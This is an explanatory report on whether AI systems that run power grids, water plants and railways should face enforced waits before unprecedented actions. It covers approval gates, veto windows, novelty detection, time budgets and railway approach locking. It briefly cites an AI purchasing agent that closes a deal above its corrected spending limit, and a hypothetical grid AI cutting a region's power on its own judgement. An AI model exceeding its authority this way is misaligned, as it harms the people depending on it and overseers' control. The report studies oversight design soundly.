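# Mandatory deliberation delays for AI controlling physical public infrastructure

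## AI control of utilities and transport, and what a deliberation delay is

A deliberation delay is an enforced wait between an AI system choosing an action and carrying it out, which gives someone time to examine the choice. The proposal would require a delay when an AI controlling physical public infrastructure (power grids, water systems, railways, roads) is about to take an unprecedented action, meaning roughly one with no relevant record of results. Routine actions would go ahead at their usual speed. For example, a system that has adjusted the same valve thousands of times could adjust it again without asking anyone, but it would have to wait, or proceed in steps, to open a dam's gate further than anyone had before.

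The effect of a mandatory deliberation delay would depend on what AI controls today and on what other equipment could stop a harmful AI output from causing damage, such as a flooded street.

### The layers of control

Power, water and transport networks are physically very different, but their operators run them in similar layers, with fast, simple equipment at the bottom and slow human judgement at the top. The power grid is the clearest example.

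The lowest layer consists of protection systems, which automatically disconnect or stop equipment when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Current heats a transmission line, for example, and if an overload lasts too long, the line disconnects regardless of what operators want. The next layer up is automatic regulation, which keeps a quantity near a target by repeatedly measuring it and making small corrections. When electricity demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and governors on the generators let in more steam or water.

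In supervisory control, people in a control room watch the whole network and change its configuration. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from European grid, rail and air-traffic operators, describes this work on a power grid. Engineers can change how lines connect, alter the output of power stations, limit consumption or draw on batteries. They find the right combination largely by hand and from experience, and test it in a simulator. Planning, the top layer, covers decisions made hours to years ahead, such as which power stations will run tomorrow and which line will be out for repair in May.

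| Layer | Power | Water | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | A relay disconnects an overloaded line | A low-level switch stops a pump before it runs dry | Trackside and onboard equipment brakes a train that passes a red signal |
| Automatic regulation | Governors hold the grid's frequency | A controller adjusts a valve to hold pressure | On automated lines, a controller keeps the train to its speed profile |
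| Supervisory control | Engineers reroute power and change generators' output | Operators open reservoir gates and change chemical doses | Dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform |
| Planning | Schedules for generation and maintenance | Seasonal plans for filling and releasing reservoirs | The timetable and planned track closures |

Protection systems stop equipment before it is damaged, but they don't replace a deliberation delay, because each one protects only its own piece of equipment. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line but shifts its current onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. A bad plan can also do great harm without crossing any limit that a relay or switch measures. For example, a reservoir gate can flood a town downstream while its motor and hinges stay well within their ratings. Mistakes of that kind are made in the supervisory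 layer, which is also where the deliberation delay mostly belongs. The delay should not apply to the protection layer, where equipment has to act faster than a person can think.

### Where AI works in 2026

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), maps the uses of AI onto these networks. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. The map uses the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that numbers equipment from sensors and motors at level 0 up to a company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads, and models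 higher up warn operators of failing equipment or recommend actions. Large language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5, sometimes working on data exported from the control network.

For a deliberation delay, whether a person acts between the AI and the equipment matters more than the level. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out, while in closed-loop control the AI's output moves equipment without human action.

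Germany's national railway uses AI in advisory mode. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes a tool that gives dispatchers recommendations when something disrupts suburban trains. After a pilot in Stuttgart, the company is introducing it in the Rhine-Main and Munich networks. Deutsche Bahn (2024) also describes a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB, which started on a section of the Berlin network in 2020 and had reached four regions by March 2024. It computes an optimal solution for the area and translates it into instructions that a dispatcher can understand and choose to follow. Richta (2025), head of operations algorithms at the railway's infrastructure company, explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz gezielt einsetzen (Teil 2)* that the railway moved from dashboards to diagnoses and forecasts, and then to systems that recommend actions. Automatic execution would be the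 obvious next step, and Mussi and colleagues report that railway operators are exploring systems that detect a problem, choose a new schedule and carry it out while supervisors adjust the settings.

ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electric load, had not gone as far by August 2025. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in use, neither of which opens or closes breakers. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. The paper describes real-time advice to control-room staff as a possible use of machine learning. ERCOT judged language models too unreliable for critical applications without expert oversight, but the models have improved quickly in the year since. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the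 US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission now funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

Closed-loop control has gone further in water. At Hwaseong in South Korea, the state water company K-water runs a treatment plant that can process 260,000 cubic metres a day. A delegation from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) visited and reported that AI runs the plant's major processes, including inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. Accounts differ on how much people still do. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded "minimal" human involvement in the chemical doses that the AI calculates. It also recorded a staff of 25 working shifts in teams of four, and a plan to extend the system to 43 K-water plants by 2024. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a showcase from an infrastructure-certification scheme, says the plant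 adjusts itself to sudden changes in water quality, such as cloudy water after heavy rain, and so "eliminates reliance on manual intervention". That wording reads like promotion, but even in Tokyo's account, AI sets the chemical doses for a public water supply while people mostly watch.

The power sector also has at least one closed loop, which runs through a market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, where software bids autonomously into the electricity market. Accepted bids determine when the battery charges and discharges.

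A mandatory delay would barely affect the German dispatchers, because their system is advisory and no train changes platform until a person acts on the recommendation. It would affect places like Hwaseong, and there would be more of them if operators ignored the agencies' advice to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop. The delay would also slow a plant's automatic response to a storm when that response is most valuable, which is also when the water is most likely to be in a state that nobody has seen before.

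### What happens when nobody answers

Deliberation delays come in three forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when nobody responds. Suppose heavy rain is filling a reservoir overnight. At two in the morning, the AI that runs the dam decides to open the spillway gate from 50 to 70 per cent. In twenty years of records, the gate has never been more than 50 per cent open. A thirty-minute delay applies. The request appears in the control room, but nobody answers because the only operator on duty is dealing with a failed pump elsewhere.

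Under an approval gate, the AI's action waits until a person approves it. If no one has answered by half past two, the spillway is still 50 per cent open and the water behind the dam is still rising. The designer has to decide whether an unanswered request stays open or lapses. *Right to History* (2026) describes a software layer that records and controls what AI agents do. If the operator has set a time limit and it passes without approval, the software treats the action as rejected. When a person does approve, the software checks the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold. A dam would also need a second check, because an opening that suited the water level at two o'clock may be too small by five, or no longer necessary.

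A veto window reverses the default. The action goes ahead when the time runs out unless someone vetoes it, so at half past two the gate moves to 70 per cent. The window protects only if someone is awake, reachable and quick, and that person has less time than the window's length suggests. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds records in numbered blocks. An AI agent has submitted a $50,000 trade that cannot go out for 64 blocks, and its owner now suspects that the agent is running tampered software. The owner revokes the agent's trading rights 5 blocks in. The ledger needs about 20 blocks to make a revocation final, so it takes effect around block 25 and the trade fails. Had the owner waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final around block 70, and the owner could not have relied on it to stop the trade. In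 general, if the window lasts *D* and a veto takes *L* to register, the reviewer has only *D* − *L* to decide, which here is 64 − 20, or 44 blocks. At the dam, *L* includes the time an on-call engineer needs to reach a terminal and log in. If that takes twenty minutes, a thirty-minute window leaves ten minutes to decide.

Staged commitment means carrying out an action in steps, with a check after each step and a way to reverse the early ones. The gate might open to 55 per cent at once, hold there while downstream gauges show how the river responds, then open to 60. The designer has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If each further step needs a person's approval, the gate stays at 55 per cent until someone gives it. If a gauge reading is enough, the gate may reach 70 per cent before dawn with nobody involved. In both cases, closing the gate will not bring back the water already released,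 though a small release normally does less damage than a large one.

Control-room researchers have named parts of this range. Mussi and colleagues describe proposals for AI that redraws the sectors of airspace that controllers supervise. At one level, called "management by consent", the AI acts only with human approval, which amounts to an approval gate. At the most automated level, the AI acts alone and people can revise the result only afterwards. A veto window falls between the two, but when nobody is at the desk, it works the same way as full automation with a thirty-minute delay.

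### Where the proposal comes from

The closest recent model for a deliberation delay comes from commerce, where AI agents have begun to buy, sell and sign on behalf of companies. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing such transactions, identifies the problem that an agent can act before anything verifies its decision. For example, a procurement agent may decide that a $40,000 part meets the specification and release the payment with no check in between. Checking the agent's authority does not help much, because an agent with all the right permissions can still request the wrong thing.

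Reid and colleagues suggested a remedy in August 2026, in a study that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and released as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. They list "clearance periods" among their controls, meaning a cooling-off time before an agent's transaction clears, in which the person or company behind the agent can intervene. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the corrected limit. A clearance period would give the company a chance to intervene. The entry is brief and doesn't specify how long the period should last. The natural reading is that a transaction clears unless someone objects, which makes the clearance period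 a veto window.

The same study also proposes mandatory transaction delays, for a different purpose. When many agents react to one signal at once, their combined action can trigger more of the same reaction, as in a market crash. A pause between decision and action slows this feedback loop, which does some good even if nobody reviews the decisions. The study acknowledges that human checks reduce a system's speed and scalability.

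Reid and colleagues did not propose the clearance period for dams. They do discuss agents that together exhaust a shared reservoir or transmission line, though each acts sensibly for its own purposes, but the remedies they offer there are usage limits, pricing, quotas and automatic circuit breakers. Applying the clearance period to physical control extends their proposal, and the two cases differ in an important way. Delaying a purchase leaves the servers in the warehouse and the money in the account, but a reservoir keeps filling while a command to open its spillway gate is on hold. The holding state is what the physical system does while an action is on hold, and in infrastructure it can be as dangerous as the action.

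A deliberation delay therefore holds back right novel actions as well as wrong ones. No rule can delay only the wrong ones, because the delay exists to give reviewers time to identify them. Whether to require it depends on how often an AI's unprecedented choices are bad, how many of the bad ones a reviewer would catch in the time available, and how much harm the holding state does meanwhile.

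## What counts as an unprecedented action

To apply the delay, a machine or an inspector must be able to identify actions that have no relevant record of results. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which records are relevant. Every action is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, since no operator has ever opened this gate with exactly this water level, inflow and wind. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the general point that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets the same state twice. With too little detail, every action has a precedent, because gates have opened before. Someone has to decide in advance how much detail counts, or the operator and the inspector will argue about every case afterwards.

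### Four kinds of novelty

The clearest case is a command that nobody has given before, such as draining a reservoir through an outlet that has stayed shut since the dam was built. A familiar command can also be unprecedented in size, such as opening a spillway gate to 70 per cent when it has never opened past 50. Both kinds can be found by searching the command log.

The log helps less when the command is familiar but the state of the system is new. Opening the gate to 30 per cent may be routine, but not while a construction crew is working in the riverbed below. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column by an academic at the US National Intelligence University, describes a hypothetical grid AI in an unprecedented heat wave. The AI concludes, with statistical confidence, that cutting off power to a region is the best choice. Grid operators have cut off regions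 before, so the command would look ordinary in a log.

Familiar commands can also combine in a way that nobody has tried. Suppose dams on two tributaries release water at their usual rates on the same afternoon, and both surges reach the same town at the same time. A test that checks commands one at a time will approve both releases. To catch the combination, the test has to compare each command with all the others still taking effect, including those from other companies' systems, and someone has to decide how far back the comparison should go.

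### Novelty, irreversibility and severity

A new action is not necessarily dangerous. The danger also depends on whether operators can restore the system afterward and how much harm a wrong choice would do. These three properties vary independently, as some invented examples show.

| Record | Can operators undo it? | Harm if wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No | Severe | Opening a spillway gate further than ever before, above a town |
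| New | No | Slight | Releasing a little stored water down an unused channel through empty fields |
| New | Yes | Severe | Supplying a district through an untried arrangement of power lines |
| New | Yes | Slight | Running two pumps in an untried order while the tanks are full |
| Familiar | No | Severe | Dosing chlorine into water that is leaving for the city |
| Familiar | No | Slight | Flushing a water main into the drain |
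| Familiar | Yes | Severe | Taking a major transmission line out of service for repair |
| Familiar | Yes | Slight | Moving a suburban train to another platform |

A delay triggered by novelty would not apply to the chlorine dose, because the plant doses water all day. Yet a wrong dose could make thousands of people ill, and the plant cannot take the water back. The same delay would hold up the action on the two pumps, which is new but can hardly hurt anyone.

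Reversibility is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because undoing a command does not always undo its effects. Operators could switch the district back to its old power lines within minutes, but if the new arrangement fails, someone on a home ventilator may die in that time.

### How to measure novelty

The simplest measure is a fixed operating envelope, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each quantity, such as gate opening, water level and flow. Software can check it instantly, and an inspector can read it on one page. However, it misses unfamiliar combinations of values that are each within their limits. If a plant measures twenty quantities and each is classed only as high or low, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations inside the envelope. Twenty years of hourly records contain only about 175,000 entries, so they can cover at most about a sixth of these combinations.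 Many of the rest are physically impossible, but the envelope does not separate them from the possible ones.

Measuring distance from past data handles combinations better. Software treats each past situation as a point, with one coordinate per measured quantity, and finds the point nearest to the present. If that point is far away, the present situation is unfamiliar. But situations that are close together can still carry very different risks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a simple measure of size would mislead. Similarly, a river level just below the top of a levee is very close to one just above it, but only the higher one overflows the levee.

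Neural networks can learn a measure of similarity, but it reflects only what their training task required. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure on those features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so an engineer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect before choosing which features to keep.

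Another approach is to train several models on the same records and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. But the models can all agree confidently on a case unlike anything in those records. Li and colleagues found that combining models does not solve the underlying problem, because being unsure which known category fits is different from recognising that none does. For example, a model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck. Models can also disagree about an ordinary case that is hard to classify. The experiments used images, and a detector that draws on the physics of a plant might do better, but any model that learns only what its task requires could fail in the same way.

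Operators can also compare the plant with a simulation of it. If the simulator predicted that closing a valve would raise the pressure by 0.2 bar and it rose by 0.6, that is good evidence of an unfamiliar state that the simulator leaves out, although a faulty pressure sensor could produce the same mismatch. The comparison is only possible after an action, so it gives no warning about the first use of a new one. A simulator that has matched the plant all year may still be wrong about a gate opening that nobody has tried.

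Even a perfect novelty detector would not identify which actions are bad. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), a study of neural networks in medicine, found that the methods best at spotting unfamiliar inputs were worse at spotting the cases the network got wrong. A delay is meant to catch mistakes, so a utility that chooses its detector by how well it spots novelty may end up with one that is worse at spotting mistakes.

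### Why most holds would be false alarms

Unprecedented actions should be rare in a mature system, so even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takes 2,000 actions a day and that 1 in 10,000 is unprecedented, or one every five days. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary actions would raise about 20 false alarms a day.

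| | Actions per day | Share flagged | Holds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary | 1,999.8 | 1% | 20.0 |

The plant would have about 20 holds a day, of which 0.18 ÷ 20.18, or about 0.9 per cent, would be justified. Reviewers would see roughly 110 false holds for each justified one, and the detector would still miss an unprecedented action about every fifty days. Each false hold needlessly delays the plant, and reviewers who are nearly always right to click "approve" may stop looking closely.

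Even if the detector caught every unprecedented action, still only about 1 per cent of holds would be justified. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to nearly half, but the results of Li and colleagues give little reason to expect a hundredfold improvement from a learned detector. The share also depends on how common unprecedented actions are, so the case for a novelty test is strongest when the AI is new to the job. If 1 action in 100 were unprecedented, as might happen in an AI's first weeks at a plant, nearly half the holds would be justified even with the original detector.

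### Agents that ask before doing something new

Cohen and Hutter tried to build the test into the AI itself. They designed an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can defer to a mentor, such as a human operator. The agent keeps many hypotheses about what its actions lead to, called world-models, and weights each one by how well it has predicted events so far. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The mentor acts instead when the agent estimates that the mentor could do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

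Cohen and Hutter proved that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Designers do not need to list the event or even know how to describe it. The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model, so it keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent has to take this model into account. Causing the event then looks worthless, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

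The probability that the agent never breaks the precedent is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*), where *w* is the weight the agent initially gave to the true model. If *c* × *w* were 0.01, for example, raising β from 99 to 99.99 per cent would raise this lower bound from zero to 99 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the true model is in the collection and that a computer can check quickly enough whether the event has happened. It covers only an event's first occurrence, so once a mentor has flooded a field, the agent may flood it again. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but Cohen and Hutter could not say how soon. Nobody could run the agent on a real plant, because the calculation is intractable for any rich collection of models.

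Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design. Their agent has learned to expect high rewards but still treats a huge loss, −*L*, as possible, so anything new seems not worth the risk. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. They also proved that, over *T* steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T* to the power 2/3.

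One precise measure of novelty is the length of the shortest rule that would read through the history and stop at the present moment. The shorter the rule, the more novel the moment. "Stop when the gate first passes 50 per cent" is short, so that moment is very novel, whereas a rule that picks out an ordinary day would need a date or a long count. By this measure, an action is unprecedented if a brief description fits it and nothing before it. This is the best answer here to how much detail should count. It also lets caution fade with repetition, because a rule for the 1,347th opening has to include that number, which makes the rule longer.

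If *L* is large enough, the agent never triggers an event before a mentor does, but the required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it cannot tell good novelty from bad. Acting on its own, it would avoid new ways of saving a town as well as new ways of flooding it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure novelty by distance, which is closer to something an engineer could build. They first show that an agent that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of its decisions is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could always have avoided one. The proof divides the situations an agent might face into many small sections, where an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An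 agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

The agent can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples and if an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. Before acting, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and if that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues proved that as runs get longer, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero.

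Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards where some mistakes are permanent. They concede that the method is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect measurements of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect novelty detector. The agent may also ask too many questions. Their limit on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* the number of measured quantities. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million decisions is about 100,000 questions with two quantities and about 530,000 with ten. Starting the agent with past data could considerably reduce the number of questions, and utilities often have decades of operators' logs.

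All of these proofs assume that the mentor answers immediately, so the system loses nothing by entering the holding state. The theorems support asking before taking a new action, but they don't show that waiting half an hour for the answer is worthwhile.

### Slow drift and emergencies

Suppose an AI raises a reservoir's normal level by one centimetre a week. Each week's level is almost the same as the last, so every step has a precedent, but after two years the water is a metre higher than anyone planned. A detector that adds each completed action to its record will never raise an alarm, because it compares each new level with a record that already includes the previous week's.

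The 2024 method avoids this because Plaut and colleagues measure distance only from situations in which the mentor answered, so the AI's own actions never become precedents. With a threshold of 20 centimetres, the AI would have to ask after about twenty weeks, and again about twenty weeks after each approval. A legal rule could copy this by counting only actions that a person has reviewed, although an operator might still approve the whole metre 20 centimetres at a time. A fixed envelope would also catch the drift, because it does not learn. Neither would catch a change that nobody measures, such as corrosion in a gate's hinge that makes a familiar opening riskier every year.

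Emergencies cause the opposite problem. In an event like the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which was the first of its kind, every command acts on an unfamiliar state. A novelty test would flag every command, and inaction too if the test covered it, so it would not help operators choose between them.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can guarantee good results, because the agent cannot tell whether acting would help every time or whether acting once would be disastrous, except by trying. Liaw and Plaut conclude that such an agent should always abstain. That makes sense in their model, where abstaining is always safe and carries no penalty, but abstaining could be the worst choice available at a reservoir about to overflow.

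A rule needs a criterion besides novelty for emergencies. It could require weighing the risk of acting against the risk of waiting, or let operators approve certain actions in advance for stated conditions. Those actions might still be untried, but someone would have examined them before the emergency.

### Whether a list would work better

A regulator could drop the novelty test and list the actions that need a delay. Inspectors could then check compliance by reading the log. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for something similar in software agents. Under its proposal, policy defines which actions are high-impact and ties the definition to particular tools, so that the AI does not have to guess from the wording of a request. The agent pauses when a precondition is missing, such as a required input, confirmation of the system's state or explicit approval.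 In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised scenarios was 75 to 92 per cent, so explicit conditions also hinder some legitimate work, though the reason for each pause is clear.

A list of irreversible actions would be hard to apply to infrastructure. Every chlorine dose is irreversible, so a literal list would halt a water plant. Reversibility also depends on the state of the system. Operators can usually reclose a circuit breaker in seconds, but not if opening it has blacked out the region. A list would also omit any action its writers didn't think of, and Cohen and Hutter built their agent because nobody can define every bad outcome in a complex environment.

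A list would work better as a filter for the novelty test. It would name the actions, reversible or not, that could cause serious harm, and the detector would check only those. In the invented example, if the list covered 40 of the 2,000 daily actions and half of the unprecedented ones, the same detector would produce about 0.4 false holds a day and 0.09 justified ones. Nearly one hold in five would be justified, and reviewers would see a hold about every two days instead of twenty a day. The detector would no longer check unprecedented actions outside the list, so the list should be too long rather than too short, and a fixed envelope should still cover every action.

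Someone also has to apply the test. For planned railway changes, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives that job to whoever proposes the change. If the change affects safety, the proposer uses expert judgement and a set of criteria to assess whether it is significant. If the change is not significant, the proposer applies its own safety method. That may suit a railway company planning new signals, but if an AI were the proposer, the system whose judgement is in doubt would decide whether anyone else needed to review the change. The novelty test should therefore run on separate software, with a record of precedents that only people can add to.

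## How much time there is before an action comes too late

A delay is safe only if it fits within the time budget, which is the time between the AI choosing an action and the last moment the action could start and still work. At the dam described earlier, suppose that 700 cubic metres of water flow in each second and 500 flow out through the half-open gate. If the reservoir covers two square kilometres, it rises by 36 centimetres an hour. When the AI chooses to open the gate further, at two in the morning, the water is 90 centimetres below the crest, so with the gate left half open it would go over the top at half past four. The gate needs fifteen minutes to reach 70 per cent, where outflow would match inflow, so it has to start moving by about twenty past four. The time budget is therefore about two hours and twenty minutes, and a thirty-minute delay fits easily.

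Only part of the time before an action comes too late is available for deliberation. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides the response to a fault into stages. Instruments need time to detect the fault and alert the operators, who then need time to understand it, plan and act. The operators must finish while the safety system can still start in time to work. The guide advises plants to check whether a small change in any of these timings would make the outcome much worse.

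### Time budgets by sector

The time available before an action comes too late ranges from milliseconds to months. Planning allows the most time, and an AI choosing a week in May for a line repair could wait weeks for an answer. Written rules set many of the shorter limits. The figures below come from the British and European grid codes and from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grid operators. They also come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US Bureau of Reclamation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), US level-crossing rules and the US rail signal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

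| Sector | Action | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Disconnecting a short circuit at 400 kilovolts | About 80 milliseconds | British grid code |
| Power | Cutting off some customers automatically once frequency falls to a set point | At most 150 milliseconds | European grid code |
| Power | Rebalancing supply and demand after losing a large power station | 15 minutes | NERC |
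| Power | Returning an overloaded interface between regions to safe flow | At most 30 minutes | NERC |
| Power | Restoring the reserves used in rebalancing | A further 90 minutes | NERC |
| Water | Countering a pressure surge in a 5-kilometre main | About 10 seconds | Calculated below |
| Water | Restoring disinfectant that has fallen too low in water leaving a plant | 4 hours | EPA |
| Water | Releasing water from Parker Dam to meet demand at Imperial Dam | About 3 days ahead | Bureau of Reclamation |
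| Rail | Starting to brake after onboard equipment detects a more restrictive signal | At most 8 seconds | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Road signals | Clearing cars off a level crossing before a train arrives | As little as 20 seconds | US level-crossing rules |
| Air traffic | Following a cockpit collision alarm's first instruction to climb or descend | 5 seconds | ICAO |

The time available to respond to a pressure surge depends on the length of the pipe. When a pump fails, a pressure wave travels along the main at roughly 1,000 metres a second and reflects back. In a 5-kilometre main, the 10-kilometre round trip takes about 10 seconds, and protective equipment has to respond within about that time.

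Some of these limits reflect what a regulator will tolerate, which can differ from the time before harm starts. People may drink poorly disinfected water well before the four hours are up. The 30-minute limit for an overloaded interface (a group of lines carrying power between regions) has to cover everything the operator does. If generators need 10 minutes to change their output, a reviewer has at most 20, and a 30-minute deliberation delay would use up the whole limit before anyone acted.

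In the fastest rows, no person has time to review anything. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took less than a minute. One type of automatic train stop does give the driver a very short veto window, in which acknowledging the signal prevents the train from braking. The Code of Federal Regulations caps this window at 30 seconds. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes, and braking unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to brake.

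### Where agentic AI fits

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for agentic AI in energy systems, meaning AI that accepts a goal, plans its own steps and chooses its own tools. The framework keeps such AI out of protection and the fastest frequency control, which work in milliseconds to seconds. Engineers can test a relay thoroughly before installing it because it responds to the same input in the same way. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it has, so last month's test may be a poor guide to what it will do today. Zhang and colleagues see the value of agentic AI in decisions that take minutes to days, where people already combine information from several sources.

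They use three criteria to decide how closely a person should supervise the agent:

- how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system
- how physically irreversible an error would be
- how much time a person has to react

For decisions made over hours or days, such as tomorrow's electricity generation plan, a person can check every output. For those made over minutes to hours, a person approves the work at selected checkpoints. For those made over seconds to minutes, such as controlling voltage or scheduling batteries, the agent acts freely within set limits and calls a person if it goes outside those limits.

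Zhang and colleagues' main example is a grid operator that revises its generation plan every fifteen minutes. The decision draws on a lot of information, the next cycle can partly correct an error, and people have minutes to respond. They choose checkpoints because a person could not keep up if they had to digest and act on every plan. A thirty-minute deliberation delay would also fail here, because two newer plans would have replaced each plan by the time a reviewer approved it.

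The criteria are sensible but have no weights or thresholds, so two engineers could agree on all three answers and still disagree about how much freedom to give the agent. The framework is also largely untested, since the few existing prototypes run on simulators. It also creates a problem for a novelty rule, because an agent controlling voltage would need a person mostly when it left its usual limits, which is when its situation is most likely to be unprecedented and the person may have only seconds to answer.

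### Enforced waits on railways and roads

Railways have enforced waits on their controllers for decades. Suppose a signaller sets a route through a junction, then cancels it as a train approaches the green signal. The signal turns red, but the train may be too close to stop. If the points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another, moved at once, the train could derail or run into the path of another train.

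Approach locking, as defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Locking, approach*, keeps railway points locked and prevents any conflicting route from getting a proceed signal until a set time after the train's signal went to its most restrictive setting. US rules require this or a similar timed lock at every controlled signal where the route or direction of traffic can change (*Approach or time locking; where required*).

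The lock is part of the interlocking, the safety equipment that checks each command against the state of the track. A signaller, or an AI doing the signaller's job, can cancel the route but cannot move the points before the lock releases. Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Release of Track Locking or Indication Locking* (2005) lets staff release approach locking by hand under set procedures, for instance after a failure, but never the interlocking between conflicting signals.

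According to SimSig, a signalling simulator, the wait ranges from 30 seconds for a slow shunting signal to several minutes on a fast main line. In Britain, RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979) tied release times to the spacing of signals, and a 1988 revision shortened them at major stations and critical junctions.

Waiting is most disruptive where trains are frequent. Greaves (2005), in *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, described the problem in New South Wales, where the lock could take 120 seconds to time out. Where signals were close together, a second train could keep a signal locked after the first had passed, which had a major effect at junctions. Greaves proposed releasing the lock as soon as the equipment detected that the train had passed. A passing train occupies the first stretch of track beyond the signal, then both the first and second stretches, then only the second. If the interlocking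 detects that sequence, the danger has passed and there is no need to wait.

A fault in a track's detection circuit can look exactly like a train. Greaves compared three versions of the release and favoured the one that checked the whole sequence, because in the looser versions a simple fault could release the points while a train was still coming. Even the strict version could fail if an intermittent fault affected both stretches of track. A deliberation delay that ended early on good evidence would save time in the same way, but its safety would depend on how reliable that evidence was.

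Traffic signals enforce much shorter waits. A minimum green time keeps the light from changing back almost immediately. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* bases this minimum on what drivers expect and how long a queue takes to clear. Yellow then warns drivers to stop, and a short all-red period, called the red clearance, lets the last cars leave the junction. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's signal manual recommends 3 to 6 seconds of yellow and normally no more than 6 seconds of red clearance. The controller may not vary the yellow from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. It may lengthen the red clearance if it detects a car about to run the light, but it may not shorten it, except in certain left-turn phases.

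These waits apply in emergencies too. When a fire engine or train needs the signals to change, Wisconsin DOT allows the controller to cut short the time for pedestrians but not the yellow. The controller can cut short the red clearance only when the signal is returning to the green it has just left. At a level crossing with 20 seconds' warning, 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red clearance would leave 14 seconds to get a queue of cars off the tracks.

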